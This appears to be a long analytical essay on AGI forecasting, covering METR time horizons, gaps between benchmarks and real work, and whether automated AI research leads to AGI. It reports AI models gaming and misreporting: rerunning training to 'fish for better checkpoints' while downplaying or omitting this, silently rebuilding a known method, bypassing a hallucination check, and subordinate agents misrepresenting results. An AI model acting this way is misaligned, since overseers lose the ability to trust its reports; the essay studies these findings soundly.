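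METR's task lengths are based on people new to the project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers in METR's small comparison. If that ratio held for larger projects, a month of an experienced engineer's work would correspond to a horizon of 5 to 18 months. Reaching that would take 2.3 to 4.2 more doublings than reaching a one-month horizon, a delay of 10 to 18 months at 4.3 months per doubling.

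Requiring higher reliability adds a further delay. With the slope of 0.6 used in the earlier examples, the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so an AI with a 50% horizon of a working week would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects them to follow a similar trend. If they do, an AI will be 99% reliable on week-long tasks 7.7 doublings after it is 50% reliable on them, or nearly three years later at 4.3 months per doubling. But an engineering team may need much less reliability than this if it can easily detect failures and try again.

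Companies' own records suggest another large adjustment. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's scale with those OpenAI and Google report for real internal work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of that size would equal a little over five doublings, or about 22 months at the same pace. Naam finds that the gap is growing, in which case adding a fixed number of months would not be enough.

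Other considerations shorten the required horizon. Engineers divide large projects into pieces, and an AI that could do the same might not need a horizon as long as the project. A company can also run many copies of an AI at once, have some check the work of others and discard the failures, so it might prefer AI to its engineers even if each copy failed often. If few projects in an AI company last more than half a year, AI wouldn't need a longer horizon than that to do the work there.

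However, the horizon covers only tasks that someone has already specified, most of which software can score. Engineers also have to decide what to build and judge whether the result is good, and an AI could improve indefinitely at specified tasks without learning to do this well. It is therefore possible that no finite horizon would be enough.

If some finite task length is enough, exponential growth limits how much uncertainty about that length changes the forecast date. Ten working years is 120 times as long as one working month, but the increase takes only 6.9 doublings, or about two years at the recent pace and four at the old one.

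## Whether success on test tasks carries over to real work

The argument from task length assumes that an agent that can complete long test tasks can also do long pieces of real work. When Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon, they cautioned that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores "remains unclear". According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, however, posts sharing METR's time-horizon graph usually imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

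When METR first published the graph, there was an obvious gap between AI's performance on tests and in jobs. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that AI could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. METR thought agents had the skills for single steps but struggled to string many together. Longer horizons would solve that problem, but test tasks also differ from jobs in other ways.

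### How a test task differs from a job

A test task has to be fair, so its instructions and files must contain everything needed to complete it. One of METR's tasks is to write a script that converts data between two formats, given some examples. An engineer with the same problem at work might first have to find out who uses the data, discover that one column has been wrong since last year, and decide whether to ask another team to change its format instead, and each of these steps could be harder than writing the script.

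Employees also know things that nobody has written down, such as which approach a colleague tried and why it failed. Neither METR's human testers nor the AI had this kind of knowledge.

Finally, METR needed tasks that software could score. Tasks whose results a computer can check quickly are called verifiable, and they are also the tasks AI companies use most in reinforcement learning.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters. They rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as mistakes that can't be undone and surroundings that change during the work. The average task had about three of these features and none had more than eight, but they thought writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than their length would predict, but improved on them at about the same rate as on the less messy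 ones. This suggests that messiness delays AI's progress without stopping it. However, even the messiest task was less messy than ordinary research, so the result may not apply to research.

### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified counts a software fix as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers of projects in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written fixes as if deciding whether to accept them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, because they were badly written, broke other parts of the software, or did not properly solve the problem.

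Maintainers were also strict with human work, accepting only 68% of the original human fixes even though the projects had adopted all of them. METR adjusted for this in reaching its figure of about half.

Suppose an agent passes the automated tests on 80% of one-hour tasks, and maintainers would accept half of those solutions. Its real success rate is then 40%. On METR's curve, with the slope of 0.6 used in earlier examples, making the tasks eight times as long would also lower success from 80% to 40%. A factor of eight is three doublings of the time horizon, or about 13 months of progress at 4.3 months per doubling.

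The agents had only one attempt and couldn't revise their work after a review, as human contributors normally do. They were also older models, from 2024 and 2025. The study therefore supports the claim that automated tests are too lenient more strongly than the claim that AI can't write acceptable code.

### METR's tests of judgement

METR has also begun to test agents on work with no automatic score. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

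In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported results from several tests of this kind. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers, who know this work well because they do it themselves, then scored the designs. The task is a good test of research judgement because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring, foresee how an agent might cheat and make sure researchers would learn something new from the result.

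Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if a design can meet METR's bar without being useful enough to run. On that reading, AI has improved noticeably in a year but still produces no evaluations that METR would use.

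Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The test was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which METR (2026) had used on Claude Opus 5.5 in September and which is based on a collection of arguments that people have rated. If the human ratings count as the right answers, a model loses marks whenever it disagrees with the raters, even when it is right. The result is harder to interpret than the one on evaluation design, where METR's researchers could say whether they wanted each proposal.

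Another task in the September evaluation, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is also AI research but has a definite score. It is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks, largely because of its strong performance on the speedrun. METR still thought the new model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. An agent in the speedrun can make up for mediocre judgement with many attempts because it can time each idea and keep whatever helps, but people designing an evaluation don't get that kind of feedback.

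Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Experts have to grade each answer, which is slow, and they may change their standards as the answers improve. So although moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is real progress, nobody can calculate a doubling time from it. The argument from task length gives dates only for work that METR can score automatically.

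### What happens when OpenAI's researchers delegate work

AI companies can see how agents do on tasks that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covered the work that the company's research staff, including managers and people who build infrastructure, give to coding agents. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded at past tasks and to sort them by how long a person would probably have needed, instead of timing people.

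OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This was reasonable, but those tasks are likely to be the most open-ended, so even these figures over-represent tasks that are easy to check.

Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, but agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

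OpenAI published a second report on 18 November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), which used an updated method. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without any human intervention:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

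OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Learning which tasks agents are good at would have raised the success rate even if the agents hadn't improved, while delegating harder work would make the figures understate the agents' improvement.

The kind of task mattered more to agents' success than its length. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The difference was 54 percentage points, while doubling the length of a task lowered success by only 11 points in October.

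METR's equation can convert the figures in the table into rough time horizons. If each band's task length is taken as the geometric mean of its limits (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is one doubling every five months, a little slower than METR's recent trend but faster than the seven-month doubling time it first reported. With only two points on each curve and a changing mix of tasks, the estimate could easily be wrong by a month or two.

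OpenAI also measured how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and by October $2,400. The heaviest tenth of users went from at least $7,000 a day to at least $23,000. EconoTimes notes that part of the increase may come from a shift to more expensive models. In August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each day of human work, and in October they ran for 5.7 per researcher. More than two-thirds of researchers had four or more agents running at once at their daily peak.

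The September report found that researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown, which would have led to more experiments anyway. OpenAI is cautious about both measures because researchers spend more of their time on the work that is hardest to automate as agents take over the rest. Progress may therefore not increase in proportion to the amount of code.

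Some of the better evidence on whether agents are useful in real work was incidental. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical support also fell, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions moved to another channel run by people. Researchers seem to be taking these problems to agents and getting answers good enough that they no longer ask a colleague.

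Agents took much less part in deciding what to do. OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings, and high-level planning was a tiny share. The researchers interviewed for the November report criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". When OpenAI asked them about ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. However, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

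OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power. The question was hypothetical, and people may misjudge how well they would cope without a tool they use all day. But it resembles the definition of an Automated Coder, which a company would have to value so much that it would rather give up all of its human software engineers than lose it. At a median of 40%, agents were very valuable but still well short of that threshold.

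In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is compatible with agents failing about two-thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks when they work unaided, because the definition allows human direction and doesn't require the agent to succeed most of the time. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is much more demanding.

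### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam argues that figures like these discredit the best-known forecasts. He uses a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the 80% time horizon that METR's data would imply, then compares it with the 80% horizon for real work inside OpenAI and Google. Besides the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps already described, he finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario implies horizons more than 110 times as long as the real ones. For the best model available on 1 September, his method gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

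Naam doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no data from real work when they built their models. He thinks benchmarks mislead because they include only tasks that a machine can mark as a success or failure, which leaves out messier ones. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

The growth is slow only when measured at 80% reliability. METR's equation, applied to OpenAI's figures for March and October, gives 80% horizons of about 13 and 16 minutes, which are close to Naam's estimate and almost flat. The 50% horizon from the same figures more than doubled. On METR's scale, the success rate rose more for the longer tasks than for the shorter ones, which flattened the curve and held down the 80% horizon. This can happen in METR's own results too. Both 80% horizons are extrapolations to tasks far shorter than those in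 the table, so they are weak evidence of how fast AI is improving at real work.

The gap is smaller at 50% reliability, but still large. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's new suite was reportedly about a working week (40 hours), 18 times the 2.2 hours for OpenAI's delegated tasks in October.

Naam records three replies from critics. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be a poor guide to time horizons. This is somewhat persuasive for his largest ratios. An 80% horizon is usually four to six times shorter than a 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should have an 80% horizon of about seven to ten hours, well below Naam's figure of 26.7 hours. That would reduce the gap with OpenAI from 133-fold to between 33-fold and 50-fold.

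Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it has published less, and he calls on it to publish more. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. But "led" means that Claude did most of a task under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings, so the figure can't be compared with OpenAI's unaided success rate. In any case, closing a 33-fold gap would take about a year and a half even at 3.6 months per doubling, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic is that far ahead.

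The third reply is that some tasks people delegate are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to get a good result from a bad idea. METR removes broken tasks from its suites, but nobody does this for real requests. If a fifth of the tasks in each of OpenAI's bands were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%. On the possible tasks alone, the October figures would be about 58% and 44%. The 50% horizon would rise from 2.2 hours to about four, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44. Even this large correction would leave a gap of roughly 12 times at 80% reliability.

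A difference in how METR and OpenAI count human time might explain more of the gap. METR's task lengths are based on newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers in METR's small comparison. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of the company's own researchers would need, OpenAI would count the same work as a much shorter task than METR would. A factor of 5 to 18 would explain most or all of the gap at 50% reliability, and a large part of it at 80%.

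It is still a mistake for a forecast to treat METR's hours as hours of an employee's work. The people AI would have to replace at OpenAI do know the code, so OpenAI's horizon is closer to what a forecaster of automated research needs, whatever the reason for the gap. Naam is right that a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks does not mean AI can be left to do a researcher's week of work. His claim that AI is improving much more slowly than forecast is less convincing, because it relies on the 80% horizon.

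### Freelance projects and very large programs

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is the most direct test of whether AI can do paid work. It contains 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis. Half had taken more than 11 hours to complete. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

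In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

If METR's equation applied to these projects with a slope of 0.6, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% would equal 5.5 doublings of the time horizon in 13 months, or one about every two and a half months. The slope might be quite different for this kind of work, so the exact figure means little. But such a rise is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is improving quickly only at programming and mathematics, because most of the projects have no automatic score and many require an eye for design.

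The index's projects still resemble test tasks in some respects. Each has a finished brief and a single product to deliver, so the agent doesn't have to find out what the client really needs or deal with the consequences of a bad decision six months later. Companies can also train their models on similar projects now that the index is well known. A score of 41.3% means people did better on most projects, including some that a freelancer finished in a day.

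Agents have done much larger pieces of work when the result is easy to check. Greenblatt has argued that they can now often complete enormous software projects when checking takes little effort and the work needs few new ideas. The C compiler that Cotra mentions is an example. A compiler translates programs into a form that a computer can run, and there are thousands of programs whose correct output is known. An agent can compile and run these programs after every change, see which ones fail, and fix the fault before building on it. It can make hundreds of mistakes and still finish because it corrects most of them early.

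The same generation of AI can therefore complete a project that would take a person months, yet fail unaided at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers give it, so no single time horizon can describe both. The argument from task length relies on METR's figure, which is a kind of average over the tasks METR chose. A different choice could have made it many times longer or shorter. The argument from automated research depends on how much of AI research can be arranged like the compiler project, with a quick test after each step. The speedrun shows that some of it can, but there is no equivalent of the compiler's thousands of test programs for choosing a research direction.

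### The gap between verifiable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make this difference a main theme of *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describing a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

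The evidence for a gap between AI's performance on test tasks and on real work is strong, but it is less clear that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures suggest that the 50% horizon for delegated research doubles about every five months, while the horizon on METR's tasks reportedly doubles every 3.6 months. At those rates, the ratio between the two horizons would roughly double in a year, even as the horizon for delegated research grew fivefold. On the Remote Labor Index, though, AI seems to have improved at least as fast as on METR's tasks. Even if the gap is growing, the available measurements show no sign that AI has stopped improving at open-ended work.

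Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They therefore recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. Their argument is mainly about when AI will change the economy. A forecaster could accept it and still expect AI to be capable of most professional work by 2030, even if companies take many more years to hand that work over. AI companies may adopt AI faster than others, since their researchers already run several agents at a time and have strong reasons to delegate more.

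## Why automating AI research might be enough for AGI

AI research differs from other work that companies might hand over to AI, because success at it could produce the abilities that AI still lacks. Some forecasters therefore treat automated AI research as the only prerequisite for AGI. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI will become able to do all the work of AI research.
2. Developers will use it for that work.
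3. The resulting research will supply whatever other abilities AGI needs.

Therefore AGI will follow once AI can do AI research.

Anyone who accepts this argument only needs to know when AI will be able to improve AI to forecast AGI. They can ignore most other things AI is bad at, such as running a hospital or negotiating a treaty.

### From Good's essay to the recent version

The idea goes back to a 1965 essay by the mathematician I. J. Good. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Good predicted that such a machine would design still better ones and cause an "intelligence explosion". The pseudonymous writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) recounts this prediction in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, an essay on how AI teaches itself.

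Good's argument started from a machine already beyond AGI, so it doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive. The recent version starts from AI that can do only AI research, and AGI is a result of the intelligence explosion instead of its cause. That makes the argument useful to forecasters, but also easier to doubt. Good's machine could by definition do anything needed to improve itself, while an AI that is good only at AI research may lack some ability it needs.

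Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, later proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so researchers now let an AI make a change, test the result and keep the change if the score improves. In July 2026 the start-up Weco announced that one agent had spent eight days rewriting another agent's code, and that the result beat a version engineers had tuned for two years. Weco claims to have reached only the lowest of three levels of self-improvement, and people still set the goals, tests and budget.

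Testing an AI's changes to itself instead of proving that they help makes self-improvement possible, but the AI can then exploit any flaw in the test. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 notes that Weco's system produced some false speed-ups, and that an earlier self-modifying agent bypassed the check meant to detect its hallucinations.

By 2026, defenders of the argument could also point to work that AI had already taken over. Clark (2026) observes in *Import AI 455* that AI writes much of the code for AI research and increasingly writes the tests and checks the code too. He concludes that AI has automated a major component of the research and speeds up everyone who works on it.

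### Sufficient but not necessary

In this argument, automated research is sufficient for AGI but not necessary. Any AGI could do AI research, since that is cognitive work, but people might build AGI without much help from automated researchers. If research judgement is one of the last abilities that AI gains, human researchers will have developed most of the others by then. Evidence that AI is bad at research therefore counts against this route to AGI, but it is weaker evidence that AGI is far away.

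The argument depends heavily on what counts as "all the work of AI research". If it means making training more efficient and raising scores on known tests, AI may do it soon, but such research might never produce an AI that can run a hospital. If it means working out how to teach AI any human job, including how to tell whether it does the job well, the third premise is almost true by definition. But an AI that could do all that would already be close to AGI, so forecasting automated research would be nearly as hard as forecasting AGI.

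Automated researchers could still get help from people in other fields. Doctors could grade an AI's diagnoses and managers could criticise its plans, while AI did the technical work of using their feedback to improve the system. The argument is most plausible in this form, but it then requires people to keep contributing, and progress may be no faster than they can give feedback.

### The parts of AI research

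Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if it trained again on the problems it got wrong. She first has to choose this experiment over twenty others and decide what to compare it with. Then she has to do the engineering work of writing the code. Running the experiment may mean managing hundreds of chips and noticing when one fails. Afterwards she has to judge whether a two-point gain is real and whether it justifies a larger test.

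The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most also predicted that AI able to pass existing engineering tests would speed up research significantly, even if it automated only part of the work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work into six categories and over sixty tasks, and rates how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. Forecasters could extrapolate the share of automated tasks, but that share could reach 95% while the remaining tasks still took up most of the researchers' time.

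Choosing experiments and judging results both require research taste. *TastyBench*, a project to measure this skill, distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. Better taste also saves computation, because a researcher who picks good experiments needs fewer of them.

### Rediscovering a human method

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI experiment that tested all the parts of research together. Two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their gains with those from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model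 had seen the SDPO paper.

On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains from breaking the rules. That 15% seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out. A company that relied on these models would have to pay people to check every result.

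Before Epoch AI finished, newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. None of the models matched the original paper's results, even when Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text. So besides lacking ideas, the models had trouble making a known idea work.

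The comparison with SDPO is harsh because SDPO is a single technique and a published success. Most research ideas fail, so a capable person with the same 3,000 hours might also have found nothing. The models' misleading write-ups are in some ways a clearer sign of trouble than their low scores, since an honest researcher who fails at least leaves a reliable record of what doesn't work.

### Answering an open-ended question

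Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more freedom. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resembles the data it learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to produce a paper, with $3,000 for model use and additional money for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

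They rejected both, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work. The other called the experiments bizarre and hard to understand.

The agents handled the engineering much better than Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators had predicted. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Instead, the agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault themselves, including a missing directory that kept crashing four rented machines. The researchers had to repair one bug in the software that ran the agents.

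The failures also came at a different stage than Owen's interviewees would have expected. The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the original authors' early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, rejected them within hours and settled for something less interesting. A person might have questioned the test before giving up the idea. One reviewer noticed that each time the agent gave up a hypothesis, it moved to a narrower and duller one.

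The agents also received good criticism. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the points that the human experts later made, mixed in with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

If AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can do good research, developers could use its verdicts as the score in reinforcement learning. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their experiment can't establish this. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked equally good.

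The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Some of its lead authors acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The researchers reran one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, and the model failed in similar ways. They could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. That limit may also have lowered Fable 5's score in Epoch AI's experiment.

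AI-written papers have done better with ordinary reviewers. One was good enough for a workshop in 2025, and another, produced with some human help, got into the main programme of a language-processing conference. Kirgis and colleagues give little weight to such acceptances, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Conference reviewing is also erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, it found that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

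### Research with a score

Agents do much better when a numerical score shows which ideas worked. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases, including a 2026 study by Wen and colleagues in which agents worked in parallel to find better ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's supervision. Their score depended on how well the strong model performed after training, and the agents did better than people in a limited comparison.

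This is a real success at research, but people had already chosen the problem and how to score it. Kirgis and colleagues argue that agents can't choose hypotheses or decide what evidence would settle a question just by raising a score.

Competitions to train a model as fast as possible offer a similar test. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* separates shallow contributions, which adjust an existing method, from deep ones, which introduce a new idea. Muon, which people invented in 2024, is a deep contribution. It is a method for updating a model's adjustable numbers, and it cut training time in one competition by 21%. AI contributions have more often been shallow, like a piece of chip software from January 2026 that beat the speed of the best human version by over 15%. Experts found its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

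The newest models may be moving beyond shallow changes. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a contest to train a small image classifier, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mostly by shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas. In a language-model competition run by the AI company Prime Intellect without internet access, no agent invented a fundamentally new method. But Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the rest, partly because they chose better experiments and read noisy results more carefully. Both skills are part of research taste, so taste can improve, at least where feedback is quick.

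Nobody knows how much of the research that leads to AGI has a score of this kind. Developers make a lot of progress by optimising measurable quantities, such as how well a model predicts text. But the abilities that AI still lacks are disproportionately ones without a good measure, because companies have already improved most of what they can measure. Automated researchers that need a score would speed up progress mainly where AI is already strong, and would help with the rest only if somebody found a way to measure it.

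### Choosing between research proposals

There is no such score for choosing what to work on, so researchers have to use human judgement as the standard. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers rated the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept only ratings given with strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. For the resulting 92 pairs, they estimate that another human expert would agree with the researchers' preference 77% of the time. The best AI model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

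Random guessing would score 50%. With 92 pairs, the standard error of a score is about five points, so the best model was only about two standard errors above chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents. Doing well on those tests does not seem to carry over to judging proposals.

The difference between 60% and 77% accuracy matters more when a researcher has to choose from many proposals. Suppose 64 proposals compete in a knockout tournament, and the judge picks the better of each pair with the same accuracy every time. The best proposal has to win six rounds. It wins the tournament 21% of the time if the judge is 77% accurate, but less than 5% of the time if the judge is 60% accurate. An automated researcher could make up for lower accuracy by trying more proposals, but each trial uses scarce chips.

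Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. But the test may not measure good judgement. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed, so the experts' preferences may be wrong. One commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither the experts nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

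*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the taste that models show in their own research proposals. Six language models wrote over 90,000 proposals using literature from no later than 2025, which were then compared with what human researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of human research but did far worse on concrete approaches. This is the opposite of what one would expect if AI were good at tactical taste and bad at strategic taste. However, the test scores proposals by their resemblance to human research, so a model with better ideas than the whole field would score badly.

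### Whether AI could find the missing ideas

Automating AI research may not be enough if today's methods can't produce good research judgement. AI might then need a new idea, as important as reasoning models, to gain that judgement, and finding the idea might itself require the judgement AI lacks. In that case, automating the easier parts of research might make coding and experiments far faster without producing the idea.

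One reply is that new ideas often turn out to be old ones from another field. Around 1960, Robert Gallager invented a method for correcting errors in messages. In 1982, Judea Pearl proposed essentially the same method, now called belief propagation, for reasoning about probabilities. Researchers did not notice the connection until the 1990s. An AI that had read every paper and could test thousands of combinations might find many such connections without being especially creative.

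The example also shows the limits of speed. People could have run belief propagation on the computers of the 1960s, but Pearl first needed to see a problem in a certain way, and easier coding would not obviously have helped him do so. Human researchers can still supply such ideas, though, and they can try more of them if AI makes each one much easier to test.

### Whether developers will use it

The second premise is the least disputed. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that the first company to automate its research could gain a decisive advantage, so companies have a strong incentive to take people out of the process. Partial automation also seems to help already, since Mowshowitz reports that METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI.

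Governments could forbid automating AI research, or companies could agree to hold back because they fear losing control of the result. A more ordinary obstacle is that companies may not be able to trust automated researchers. If these systems keep overstating their results, as they did in Epoch AI's experiment, a company that lets them work unsupervised may waste months on methods that don't work. Kirgis and colleagues found less overstatement. Some of their subordinate agents misrepresented results five times, and the agent in charge caught every case before the final draft.

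### Abilities that need experience of the world

Even if AI comes to do all the work of AI research, the third premise can still fail if some of the missing abilities depend on data that research can't produce. An AI that makes five-year plans for companies has to wait five years to see how the plans turn out. Even then, it may be hard to tell which decisions mattered and which companies were lucky. AGI in the sense used here doesn't have to do manual work, but some cognitive work, such as planning an operation or designing a factory, may require physical experience that an AI could get only through robots. Much of what skilled people know is also tacit, meaning they can't fully explain it and nobody has written it down.

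Turning a working demonstration into a public service can take many years, as it did with driverless cars. In 2007 several cars drove themselves around a mock city in a competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Members of the public could first order a driverless taxi thirteen years later, in one American city. Engineers spent much of that time on rare situations, which they discover by driving the cars.

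Faster research shortens only part of the time it takes to develop a new ability. Suppose an ability would take human researchers ten years to develop, with six years of thinking and programming and four years of waiting for data. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times as fast, those six years become about seven months. The waiting still takes four years, so the ability arrives in about 4.6 years.

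The usual reply is that better researchers would find ways to learn from less data. People show that this is possible, since a child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, while developers train leading language models on more than ten trillion. New chief executives also rely on skills they learned in other jobs, rather than on experience running thousands of companies. If better methods also cut the data required in the example by a factor of ten, the four years would become about five months and the total would fall to one year.

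The fact that people learn quickly doesn't show how hard it would be to build an AI that does, because evolution may have given people much of that ability. Current AI is notably weak at learning quickly. Kirgis and colleagues cite Epoch AI's board-game test, in which leading models could take notes on what they had learned but still had not improved after 30 games.

However, researchers can measure how quickly a method learns by inventing new games and counting how many rounds it needs to play each one well. Automated researchers already do best on this kind of problem, so they might make fast progress on it. It is uncertain whether methods that learn games quickly would also learn quickly in hospitals and boardrooms, where the goals are vaguer and the feedback is much less clear.

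Slow feedback may also matter less than it seems. Researchers can train an AI on records up to 2015 and check its predictions against what had happened by 2020, without waiting five years. Such records don't show what would have happened if a company had chosen differently, so they are better for learning to predict than for learning to decide. A thousand copies of an AI working for a year also gain a thousand years of experience, including much of the tacit knowledge of the people they work with, but none of them sees how a five-year plan turns out.

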